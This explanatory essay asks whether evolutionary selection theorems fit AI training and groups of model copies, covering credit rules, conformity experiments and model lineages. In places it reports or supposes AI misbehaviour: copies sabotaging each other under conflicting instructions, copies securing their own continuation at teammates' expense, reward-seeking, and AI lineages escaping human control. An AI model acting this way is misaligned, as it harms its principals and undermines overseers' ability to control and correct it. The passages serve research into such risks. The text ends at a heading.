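For natural selection, M comes from the variation in the population. Suppose beak length in a population of birds has a variance of 4 square millimetres, and each extra millimetre raises relative fitness by 0.05. The average beak length then increases by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 millimetres in a generation. If all the beaks were the same length, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average.

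A network in training has only one value for each weight, so it has no variance of this kind. Frank connects selection to training by letting the population shrink around its average until a single set of values remains. Something else must then replace the variance, and in the simplest methods it is a step size that the programmer picks.

Frank says explicitly that the law is a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't establish that training is a form of selection. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative" because it labels the parts of a training method without identifying an evolving population that would produce them.

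Grimmer starts from such a population. It is large and asexual, and Grimmer divides it into small sub-populations and derives how the average of one of them moves. The resulting equation matches several standard training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random sample of the data. But the match is faithful only if the programmer adds noise of a particular size:

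noise variance = mutation variance − change in the sub-population's variance

In ordinary training, the randomness comes from the choice of data and is not linked to a mutation rate. Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, also needs a change to its momentum term to fit the theorems' assumptions.

The comparison is also incomplete on the biological side. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives a standard formula for how average traits respond to selection and interprets it as a learning rule. The learning method that evolution resembles depends on how variation in a population relates to random fluctuations in selection. Biologists have measured the variation extensively, but according to Vanchurin nobody has directly measured the fluctuations.

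### Three behaviours under two rules

The choice of M can change which behaviours spread. Suppose a model can respond to a request in three ways, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first earns a reward of 0 and the other two each earn 1, so the average reward is 0.4.

Biologists use the replicator equation for selection among types that breed true. In it, each type grows at a proportional rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The two rewarded behaviours therefore grow at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the unrewarded one shrinks at 0.4.

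The plain policy gradient is a basic method of reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards. In a simple version, the model stores one score for each behaviour. Its probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three. Training changes each score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a behaviour's proportional growth is the change in its score minus the probability-weighted average change. That average is −0.084 here, so the second behaviour's proportional growth is 0.18 − (−0.084) = 0.264.

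| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Growth under the replicator equation | Change in score | Growth under the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 | −0.156 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.264 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | +0.144 |

The policy gradient favours the more common of two equally good behaviours because a model learns only from what it tries. Here, the model tries the second behaviour three times as often as the third. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways a model's starting point affects the outcome of training.

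The gap widens as training continues. Under the replicator equation, the second behaviour stays three times as common as the third, so when the unrewarded behaviour has fallen to 1%, the other two are at about 74% and 25%. Under the policy gradient with small steps, they are at about 95% and 4% at that point.

Both rules raise the average reward at every step, but they measure distance differently and so differ in which direction is steepest. Stillwell (2026), in *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, cites a result by Akin and Shahshahani that selection follows the steepest direction when distance is measured by Fisher information. On that measure, a move from 1% to 2% is longer than a move from 50% to 51%. The plain policy gradient measures distance by the changes in the scores. A method called the natural gradient uses Fisher's measure, and in this example it would give both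 rewarded behaviours a growth rate of 0.6.

In Grafen's terms, the plain policy gradient introduces frequency dependence. The second and third behaviours have equal rewards, yet one grows faster because it is already more common. A behaviour with an above-average reward can even become less likely. Suppose instead that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and the rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, for an average of 0.56. The replicator equation raises the second behaviour's probability, but the policy gradient lowers it, at a relative rate of about 0.017, because most of the gain goes to the first.

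### Answers as a population

Although a model in training is a single network, the answers that it might give can be treated as a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this for language models. Each member of their population is a question paired with a possible answer, and its frequency is the probability that the pair occurs. After a training step, the ratio of the new probability to the old one, ω, plays the part of relative fitness. If s measures some trait of an answer, then

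change in the average of s = cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

This is the Price equation, including the last term, which earlier sections left out by assuming fair inheritance. That term covers changes in the trait itself. It is zero for any trait that a reader could see in the answer. Whether an answer flatters the user, for example, doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for a pattern inside the network, because a later version may represent the same idea differently.

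The equation holds for every training method, because it defines fitness by how the probabilities changed. In the three-behaviour example, the covariance correctly gives the third behaviour's gain as 0.1 × 0.144 = 0.0144 per unit of step size. Link V also requires the change to equal the covariance with the maximand, which here is reward, and that covariance is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Soubki and colleagues used the equation to study traits that training changes but does not reward. They first simulated a model with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a label that had no effect on reward but was correlated, positively or negatively, with how good the answers were. The label spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, much as the neutral markers in Okasha and Paternotte's argument would.

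Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as that another person had suggested answer D, and only correct answers earned a reward. The share of correct hints varied across runs, from 10% to 90%. To measure the effect, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The sum of the covariances from each step closely matched the measured change.

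They call the trait a hitchhiker because the reward was not explicitly based on it. But the habit helped to earn the reward in this experiment, because following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The simulated label is a purer case of hitchhiking.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues asked a similar question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026): why do some traits become more common during reinforcement learning? The team, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. Their framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, but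 whether a model trained this way has reward as its goal is a separate question.

The essay *Physics of RL* shows how variety could have this effect. In its model, practicing a general strategy in one environment can also improve that strategy in others, so adding environments helps the general strategy more than it helps tricks that work in only one place. The essay warns against taking the details seriously. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task by one kind of reasoning does nothing for the other kind, which the essay describes as unrealistic.

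The replicator equation also has no counterpart to this kind of transfer. When one type of beetle reproduces, the other types keep their own traits, whereas training that changes the weights to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of related answers, including answers to questions the model has not yet seen.

### Training as development

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) rejects the comparison between a single training run and natural selection. It calls such a run "developmental optimisation" and places selection among whole trained models and the lineages that descend from them. On this view, training resembles an animal's growth and learning, as when a young bird becomes better at flying without any differences in reproduction being involved.

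Dalla Riva and Soubki et al. can both be right because they count different things as members of the population. The choice matters for the theorems because selection shapes those members into maximizing agents. If the members are answers, the theorems could show at most that answers come to look designed for earning reward. Claiming that selection has shaped models as agents requires a population of models.

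A broader definition of selection would avoid this requirement. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that a single system can undergo selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as a case because weights far from the optimum change quickly and weights near it hardly change. Arthur admits that the gradient biases the variation, and compares this to selective breeding.

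Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, look for the variation inside the network instead. A network starts with random weights, and training strengthens the useful patterns among them and weakens the rest. Erden and Faltings note that training never replenishes this initial variation, whereas mutation keeps adding new variation to a biological population.

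Both comparisons may help explain how training produces complex abilities, but they don't make the six links apply. The links depend on covariances between fitness and genes across many individuals, and Arthur's definition is meant for systems without such a population.

### Model lineages

Whole models do form a population in the ordinary sense. Dalla Riva lists four conditions under which they undergo Darwinian selection: new models inherit much of their structure from earlier ones, lineages differ in what they inherit, more successful models are more likely to have successors, and success depends on the performance of the whole model.

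The standard equations of population genetics also require that each model stay fixed while it is in use, that its success not depend on which rivals exist, and that developers choose parents in proportion to success. Dalla Riva simulated selection of this kind on small language models trained on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Average error fell slowly but persistently over the generations, with about as much random variation as the theory predicts.

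Real AI development meets the theorems' assumptions to different degrees.

**Reproducing units.** It is not obvious whether a model's offspring are its running copies or the new models developed from it. The two counts can rank models differently. A firm might run a million copies of one model and retire it without a successor, but use another model with only a thousand copies as the starting point for five new ones. Successors matter more for long-term change, just as the new queens that an ant colony rears matter more than its sterile workers.

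A successor may also have several parents. It can start from one model's weights, learn to imitate the answers of another, and use training methods from a third. Dalla Riva treats such borrowing between lineages as harmless if it only speeds up improvement. But this borrowing makes it harder to attribute each model's success to a single ancestor.

**Faithful inheritance.** Copying weights reproduces a model exactly, which is more faithful than any biological reproduction. This assumption is harder to satisfy for successor models, because developers rarely make a new model without changing something.

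Suppose a population has two models, with politeness scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The more polite one has three successors and the other has one, so their relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. If the successors were exact copies, average politeness would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. If developers also make every successor 0.05 less polite, it rises only to 0.45. The covariance between fitness and politeness accounts for the rise of 0.10, but not for the developers' reduction of 0.05.

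The theorems leave out mutation, which in nature is undirected and tends to erode adaptation. But developers change models on purpose, and many of their changes are improvements. A model may therefore look designed because engineers designed it, even if it never competed with another model.

Dalla Riva treats directed engineering as harmless as long as it aims at the same target as selection. This is reasonable for predicting where a population of models is heading, but less helpful for deciding whether a trait is an adaptation, because an adaptation in Gardner and Grafen's sense is a product of selection. To decide that, a researcher would have to separate the effect of choosing among models from the effect of redesigning them.

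**Fitness independent of rivals.** The theorems allow models to compete for a limited number of places, but they assume that rivals don't change which model is best. A model that specializes in legal work may do well if it is the only one of its kind and badly if nine others already exist, in which case there is no single best model for the population to approach.

Shared risk can have the same effect. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider copies of an AI agent that all face the same conditions at once. In 80% of generations the environment rewards finishing a task, and in the other 20% it rewards obeying a rule of conduct. Copies reproduce only if they take the rewarded action.

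A copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, although its average copy succeeds only (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68% of the time.

Suppose these two lineages compete for a fixed number of places and start with half each. When the environment rewards the task, the task-only lineage rises to 1/1.8, or about 56%. Otherwise it falls to zero, so its average share is about 44%. If it had started as a tiny minority, its average share would have stayed almost unchanged. The same behaviour therefore does worse when it is common, even though the copies interact only by competing for places.

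**A stable standard of success.** Brennan and colleagues also show that a test environment rewarding only finished tasks favours the task-only lineage, but that this lineage disappears if developers then release it into a world that sometimes rewards conduct.

Developers also judge models by a different standard from the one that much of training uses. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, but firms choose which models to keep and build on based on benchmark results, performance in use and user preferences. Dalla Riva points out that a valid proof and an invalid one may differ very little as sequences of words, yet the difference matters a great deal in evaluation. A model could therefore be nearly perfect at prediction and still be replaced by another model.

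Dalla Riva concludes that the assumptions are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market for language models. The most damaging departures from these assumptions are strong dependence on rivals, rapid changes in what counts as success, and engineering that changes the objective.

### Which links survive

If successors were exact copies, success depended only on the model, and the standard stayed the same, a model lineage would be formally like an asexual organism. All six links would hold, and the quantity maximized would be the expected number of successors. Benchmark performance could take its place only if developers gave each model successors in proportion to its score. A firm that always builds on its top model does not meet this condition, because a model that scores 90 gets all the successors while one that scores 89 gets none.

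The table compares the simple policy gradient, with reward as the maximand, with developer selection as firms practise it.

| Link | Plain policy gradient | Developer selection in practice |
|---|---|---|
| I: all optimal, so no change | holds | fails if developers redesign models that are already equally good |
| II: all optimal, so no variant spreads | holds | fails if a model gains from being rare |
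| III: all equally short, so no change | holds | fails for the same reason as link I |
| IV: all equally short, so some variant would spread | holds, but rare behaviours spread slowly | fails if a better model needs many users before it succeeds |
| V: change equals covariance with the maximand | fails | fails, because the covariance leaves out redesign |
| VI: no change and no possible invader, so all optimal | holds | fails if link IV fails |

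The qualification to link IV in the second column can be severe. Suppose a model gives a rewarded answer once in a thousand tries and an unrewarded one the rest of the time. Under the replicator equation, the rewarded answer initially grows at a rate of almost 1. Under the plain policy gradient, it initially grows at about 0.002, 500 times slower. A behaviour that would spread in a biological population may therefore remain rare throughout a training run.

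The second column also assumes that every behaviour has its own score, but in a real network all behaviours share the same weights. Links I and III still hold, because if every answer earns the same reward, no change in the weights can raise the average. But training can also stop while some answers earn more than others, if every small change that makes the good answers more likely makes bad ones more likely too. Link VI then fails as well, because the model still gives answers worse than its best even though nothing is changing and no better answer is spreading.

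## Do copies of one AI model meet the conditions?

Copies of one AI model come close to meeting both conditions of the 2009 theorem. They share their weights, much as members of a clonal group share their genes, and most of them stop running at the end of a task without leaving descendants. But whether training improves what the copies achieve together also depends on which differences between copies developers pass on, and on which copies' results count when training rewards an action.

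### What counts as the group

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives one way to apply biological terms to AI. An individual is an AI instance, defined as the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is all the instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting a few months to a year, and an instance's offspring are the instances that continue into the next cycle. These definitions are assumptions of a formal model, not findings about real AI systems.

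The theorem also needs groups, and there are at least two ways to draw them.

| In the theorem | If the group is every copy of a model | If the group is one team on a task |
|---|---|---|
| Member | one running copy | one copy in the team |
| Other groups | rival models | other teams |
| Group genotype | the weights, and anything else that successors inherit | the members' weights, prompts and memories, if later teams inherit them |
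| Group phenotype | everything the copies do | how the team divides up and does its work |
| Offspring | copies of successor models in the next cycle | later teams with the same set-up |

If a group consists of all the copies of one model, the population is only a few competing models. But Gardner and Grafen assume a very large population, divided into groups of equal size. With so few models, one firm's bankruptcy could change the population average more than any difference in quality between the models.

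If each team of copies counts as a group, there may be thousands of groups, but they may not differ in anything that later teams inherit. Suppose 1,000 teams all use the same weights. Half get clear instructions and finish six tasks each, while the others get vague instructions and finish four. If nobody reuses the instructions, the gap in performance won't affect later teams, however large it is. Sharing weights then removes selection between teams as well as within them.

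A similar choice of unit arises in law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns liability for AI agents, argues that an agent with coherent goals may need a shared memory, a shared context or a swarm of subagents in addition to a set of weights. A researcher can apply the theorem without settling that question first, by defining the group either way and then checking whether the links between selection and optimality hold for it.

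### Which differences between copies are inherited?

Two aphids from one clone remain clone mates even if one grew up on a poor leaf, because clonality depends only on what offspring inherit. A prompt that affects one copy for an hour and then disappears is like the leaf. A prompt is more like a gene if later copies receive it because an earlier copy did well with it.

A simulation shows how prompts could become heritable in this way. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who initially prefer different AI models and give them different general directions. Each user compares results with a randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's model and direction. Under the standard form of the copying rule, at the strength used in the simulation, a user has about a 73% chance of copying a peer who scored one point higher and about a 27% chance of copying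 one who scored one point lower. Successful directions therefore spread, even among users of the same model. The simulation assumes that users imitate one another, so it isn't evidence of how often real users do.

Copies can also inherit differences through memory. Animals don't pass on learned skills genetically, but Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits. Copies that all read and write one shared file of lessons remain alike, but if each copy has its own file and passes it to its own successors, heritable differences will build up even among copies with identical weights. Tools are also part of a copy's inheritance if successful copies hand them on, whereas a web browser that comes with a particular job is part of the copy's surroundings.

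Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, changes the weights themselves. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) provides evidence that such variants have descendants. It studied about two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Models from the same family tree had significantly more similar descriptions than models paired at random. Descriptions were also much more alike among models from the same generation of a tree, such as siblings and cousins, perhaps because developers were making similar changes at the same time. The study compared the words in these descriptions, which may not match how the models behave.

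Relatedness among copies can therefore vary from one inherited feature to another. In a team of unmodified copies, it is 1 for the weights but could be 0 for the prompts if each member's prompt came from an unrelated source. Organisms have a milder version of this problem. In humans, for example, relatedness for mitochondrial genes can differ from relatedness for genes in the nucleus.

### Copies that leave no descendants

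A typical copy answers a request and stops, and the next copy starts from the stored weights, so the stored weights are like a queen and the running copies are like her sterile workers. Twyman and Gardner's theorem fits this arrangement better than the 2009 version does, which allows for sterile members only if roles are not yet fixed when a biologist counts the group. The copies are more closely related to the stored weights than most workers are to their queen. As long as every new copy starts from the stored weights, no copy can gain descendants at another's expense. This does not solve the problems with treating developers' choices as natural selection.

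Competition returns if developers give some copies descendants and not others, for example by preserving one copy's memory, starting many new copies from its saved state (a fork), or training the next model on its outputs.

Suppose a team of four copies shares a limited computing budget. If they share it equally, each scores 6 points, for a total of 24. If one copy takes more than its share, it scores 8 and the others score 4 each, for a total of 20. If developers train the next model on the highest-scoring copies, it will learn to take more than its share, but if they train it on everything the highest-scoring teams did, it will learn to share equally.

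The four copies had identical weights and equal prospects before they started. But once one copy takes more than its share, its prospects differ from the others', and the model can learn from that difference in training. So equal prospects at the start are not enough, and training must also give all members of a team equal credit for the result, whatever each of them did.

### Two copies with one policy

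A small example shows how much the credit rule matters. Two copies of a model play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each copy therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Both copies follow the same policy of cooperating with probability x, and they choose independently.

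Developers could credit each action with the score of the copy that took it, or with the joint score of the pair.

| Action and credit rule | Credit if partner cooperates | Credit if partner defects | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, own score | 3 | 0 | 3x |
| Defect, own score | 5 | 1 | 1 + 4x |
| Cooperate, joint score | 6 | 5 | 5 + x |
| Defect, joint score | 5 | 2 | 2 + 3x |

The advantage of cooperating is its expected credit minus the expected credit for defecting:

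own score: 3x − (1 + 4x) = −(1 + x)

joint score: (5 + x) − (2 + 3x) = 3 − 2x

Training makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. The copies share the same weights under either kind of credit, but only joint credit teaches them to cooperate. It makes the advantage of cooperating always positive, and each copy ends up with 3 points. With own-score credit the advantage is always negative, so the copies learn to defect and each ends up with 1 point.

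The two advantages differ by 4 − x, which is the amount that one copy's cooperation adds to its partner's expected score. Hamilton's rule would count this benefit in full, because clone mates have a relatedness of 1:

1 × (4 − x) − (1 + x) = 3 − 2x

Joint credit therefore gives the same result as Hamilton's rule for a clone, while own-score credit gives the result for unrelated individuals. If developers counted the partner's score at half weight, the advantage would be 1 − 1.5x. Training would then settle at x = 2/3, where each copy averages about 2.56 points.

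Selection between whole policies would favour cooperation even if each copy kept its own score. If x, the probability that each copy cooperates, is 0.5, the copies average 2.25 points each, and if x is 0.6, they average 2.44. A developer who compared two models by these averages would keep the more cooperative one. Natural selection on clones works the same way, because a new gene changes the behaviour of every member at once. Own-score training instead favours actions that raise one copy's score while its partner's behaviour stays the same.

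We can also describe this result with the Price equation by treating the actions as the population, as Soubki and colleagues did with answers. When x is 0.5, the covariance between cooperating and a copy's own score is −0.375. This is the sum of a between-pair term of +0.25, because pairs with more cooperation score higher, and a within-pair term of −0.625, because a defector outscores a cooperating partner. Giving both copies the pair's average score removes the within-pair term and leaves the +0.25, so joint credit is a form of repression of competition among actions.

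The example depends on the copies choosing independently. If they always made the same choice, cooperating would earn each copy 3 and defecting would earn it 1, so even training with own-score credit would produce cooperation. Joint credit becomes harder to use as teams grow. In a team of 1,000, the total score depends mostly on the other 999 copies, so training needs many more trials to detect the effect of one copy's action.

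### Successful together or merely alike?

Even when all copies of a popular model do well, each may do so independently of the others, like the aphids that Okasha and Paternotte describe. To test for this, Okasha and Paternotte imagine changing one member and ask whether the change would affect only that member's prospects or the whole group's.

Suppose four customers each use one copy of a model. Next year, a satisfied customer will run three copies and a dissatisfied one will run one. If we alter one copy so that it does poor work, it leaves one successor and the others still leave three each, so the copies are alike but have no common fate. Now suppose the firm instead gives every customer the same number of copies, based on average satisfaction. After the same change, each copy leaves 2.5 successors, so the four have a common fate.

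Passing the test doesn't show that the copies help one another, because they work alone in both versions. A habit of leaving clear notes for the next copy would be better evidence of a group adaptation, if the notes took time to write and helped only later copies. Researchers would also have to show that the habit spread because it made groups more successful, not because an engineer asked for it.

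A failure that stops every copy of a model at once might seem to give the copies a common fate. Lo and Zhao consider such a breakdown, caused for example by a fault in the model's weights or data centres, after which humans restore only the copies that have helped them. Helping uses up a fraction c of a copy's resources, and a breakdown happens with probability p in each cycle. If humans always identify the helpers, offer no other reward, and are the only ones who can restore copies, then in the fastest-growing lineage a share p/c of the copies help, up to 100%. With p = 2% and c = 5%, the share is 40%. A lineage that never helped would grow faster in normal cycles, but the first breakdown would wipe it out.

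This result also requires copies to choose independently. If all copies of a lineage always acted together, the best policy under the same assumptions would be to help in every cycle, since the lineage would die out if a breakdown came when nobody was helping.

Lo and Zhao's copies fail together, but each is restored separately. If one helper stopped helping, it would lose its own chance of restoration, while the others would keep theirs. The copies therefore do not pass Okasha and Paternotte's test, although humans could change this by restoring or retiring the whole model based on its overall record.

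### Superorganisms of copied minds

The idea that copied minds might form superorganisms predates today's language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, programs that reproduce the workings of particular human brains. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues from economics and evolutionary theory and reports no experiments.

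Shulman notes that human workers perform much better at some times than at others. The owner of an emulation could save its state when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply productivity severalfold, but only if the copies accepted deletion. In a market where anyone can copy workers cheaply, wages would fall until they barely paid for computing power. Even a modest advantage would then let groups that accepted deletion outbid emulations that wanted to survive as individuals.

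Regular deletion would also keep the copies alike, if each were replaced by a new copy of the same saved state before experience could change its values. The single-celled stage in an animal's life similarly helps keep the animal's cells genetically alike.

Shulman also proposes that owners could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. This could weaken the copies' unity if owners judged each copy separately, because a copy that withheld useful information from the others might become the template. Shulman expects shared values to prevent such behaviour, but selection on individual scores would work against those values. Judging whole teams instead would avoid the problem.

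The economist Robin Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, which also argues without new data. Hanson accepts that coordination can bring large gains but doubts that it requires shared values. Property rights, contracts and trade already coordinate people with different values, and an emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before the copies existed. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

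Hanson also thinks that keeping values shared would require sacrifices. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change along with their skills. An owner could prevent this by always returning to one saved state, but would lose what the copies had learned. The best single copy for an average of many tasks might be much worse at each task than a specialist, and merging the specialists into one mind may be hard. In a later addition, Hanson expects workers on a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, which would help them coordinate "a bit better", but sees no reason to expect the same of much larger groups.

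Today's AI models avoid some of the difficulties on both sides. Developers can restart a copy without persuading it to accept deletion, and they can train one model on results from many kinds of work, which partly merges what different copies have learned. But Hanson's point about specialists still applies, and the many fine-tuned variants on Hugging Face suggest developers find specialization worthwhile. A group that keeps and builds on such variants is no longer clonal.

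### Do AI models have descendants at all?

Evolutionary biologists have asked whether AI could take part in a transition in individuality, in which independent entities become parts of a new unit and share its reproductive fate. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that today's large language models mostly show "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but the models don't reproduce independently. On this view, the theorem has no population of reproducing groups to apply to. Lo and Zhao, however, count the copies that continue into the next training cycle as offspring.

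Each view fits some cases better than others. A chat service that one firm keeps updating resembles a single organism that changes as it ages. Models on Hugging Face form branching family trees, in which one model can give rise to several others, some of which have successors of their own.

Rainey is mainly interested in groups that combine humans with AI. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey 2023) argues that outside arrangements can create heritable differences between such groups. For example, society might give each child an AI system derived from those the child's parents used. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg 2025) suggests that growing interdependence could eventually make humans and AI one individual on which selection acts as a whole. The 2026 paper warns that humans might not control such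 an individual. It cites the precedent of the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus.

All three papers are arguments, and Rainey calls the 2026 analysis of humans and AI speculative. Humans and AI systems are not clones, so groups that combine them would need something else to align their interests. Rainey expects that AI lineages that reproduced on their own would develop conflicting interests and need policing or sanctions. The idea of outside arrangements also applies to teams of copies. A developer who scores whole teams and starts new ones from the complete setup of the best creates heritable differences between teams, even if the copies could never reproduce by themselves.

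Whether developers keep that control is disputed. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that evolutionary methods in current AI development amount to domestication, because humans choose the benchmarks and decide what to copy. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) first invokes the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. This argument supports preparing for an ecosystem scenario but does not show that one is close.

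Whether a breeder or an ecosystem selects the copies matters for both of the theorem's conditions. A breeder can keep all copies on the same weights, erase their separate memories and credit them jointly. In an ecosystem, a copy that secured its own continuation at its team's expense would leave more descendants than its teammates, and selection within the group would return.

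## How do groups of copies behave in experiments?

In experiments, copies of one model often make the same choices and follow one another, but they cooperate unreliably. Copies with conflicting instructions may sabotage each other. The experiments use language-model agents, which are language models that can take actions such as writing files or sending messages. Successful groups cannot leave more successors in any of these experiments, so none of them tests whether the theorems apply to copies of AI models.

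### Four things that look alike

Ten copies of a model could all settle on the same plan for at least four reasons, and a researcher has to change the situation to tell these reasons apart.

| Explanation | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same dispositions | each copy would choose the plan by itself | run each copy alone and see whether it still chooses the plan |
| Conformity | each copy chooses what it sees others choosing | show it a different majority and see whether it switches |
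| Cooperation | each copy accepts a lower score to raise the others' scores | make helping costly, rule out repayment, and see whether it still helps |
| Flexible pursuit of one outcome | the group reaches the same result by different routes | block the usual route or remove a member, and see whether the rest adjust |

More than one explanation can be true of the same group.

### Same weights, same choices

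Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments with groups of Claude models. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, the same name. Because all 30 started together, the most likely explanation for the matching names is that the agents had the same dispositions. In another experiment, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

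Identical choices can harm a group. When agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their scores. In the earlier two-copy example, copies that always made the same choice would do best by cooperating, but these agents made matching choices without getting that benefit.

Copies also stop acting alike when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told each of three copies of one model to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the trials ended in a truce, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled.

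### Agreeing for no reason

The largest experiment on conformity used groups of up to 1,000 agents. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Every group consisted of copies of one model, but the agents did not know this. Each agent saw the others listed under random names and described as "friends", along with which of two meaningless options each one supported, and then picked an option itself. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing.

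For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing option A was close to

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a group supports A, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, an agent picks A about 77% of the time, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, it picks A only 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink.

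For most models, the agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened in larger groups, so each model had a group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents.

This experiment can show only conformity, because agreeing required no sacrifice from the agents and accomplished nothing. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports De Marzo's own caution that the study found only a basic ingredient of coordination, not cooperation on anything complicated. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up preprints suggest the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and adopt unsafe values.

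Conformity can be useful if agents copy whoever is doing well. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) examined this in a search game where agents could see one another's guesses. Language-model agents copied more than human players did, but the correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was only 0.25. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms playing the same game.

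### Groups that settle on a word their members disfavour

A group can also reach a result that its members would not choose alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two agents at a time each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The study's 2025 preprint gives the payoffs as +100 and −50. The prompt told each agent to maximize its own points, and agents remembered their last five encounters.

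Each group again consisted of copies of one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen QwQ-32B. According to NERDS (2026), the research group of one of the study's authors, the agents were never told that they were in a group. To simulate large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to output each word in every possible state of memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched choices made by the models themselves.

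With no memory of earlier encounters, Llama produced "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". To see how such a reversal can happen, suppose a model with an empty memory outputs A 60% of the time. After a match on B it always repeats B, but after a match on A it still switches to B a third of the time. B can then take over, even though every agent was initially more likely to output A.

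Group size affects the result because chance has more influence in small groups. A small group may adopt the weaker word if a few early pairs happen to match on it, but in a large group such accidents average out. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

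Testing one copy with an empty memory would therefore not show what a group will do. But the agents didn't need a group goal to produce this result, since each was only trying to match its current partner. Matching also raised the agent's own score, so the game doesn't test whether agents would give up some of their score to help others. Flint and colleagues call the outcome "collective misalignment", but they mean that the group's choice differed from its members' initial preferences, not that it conflicted with human values.

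### Cheating that spreads

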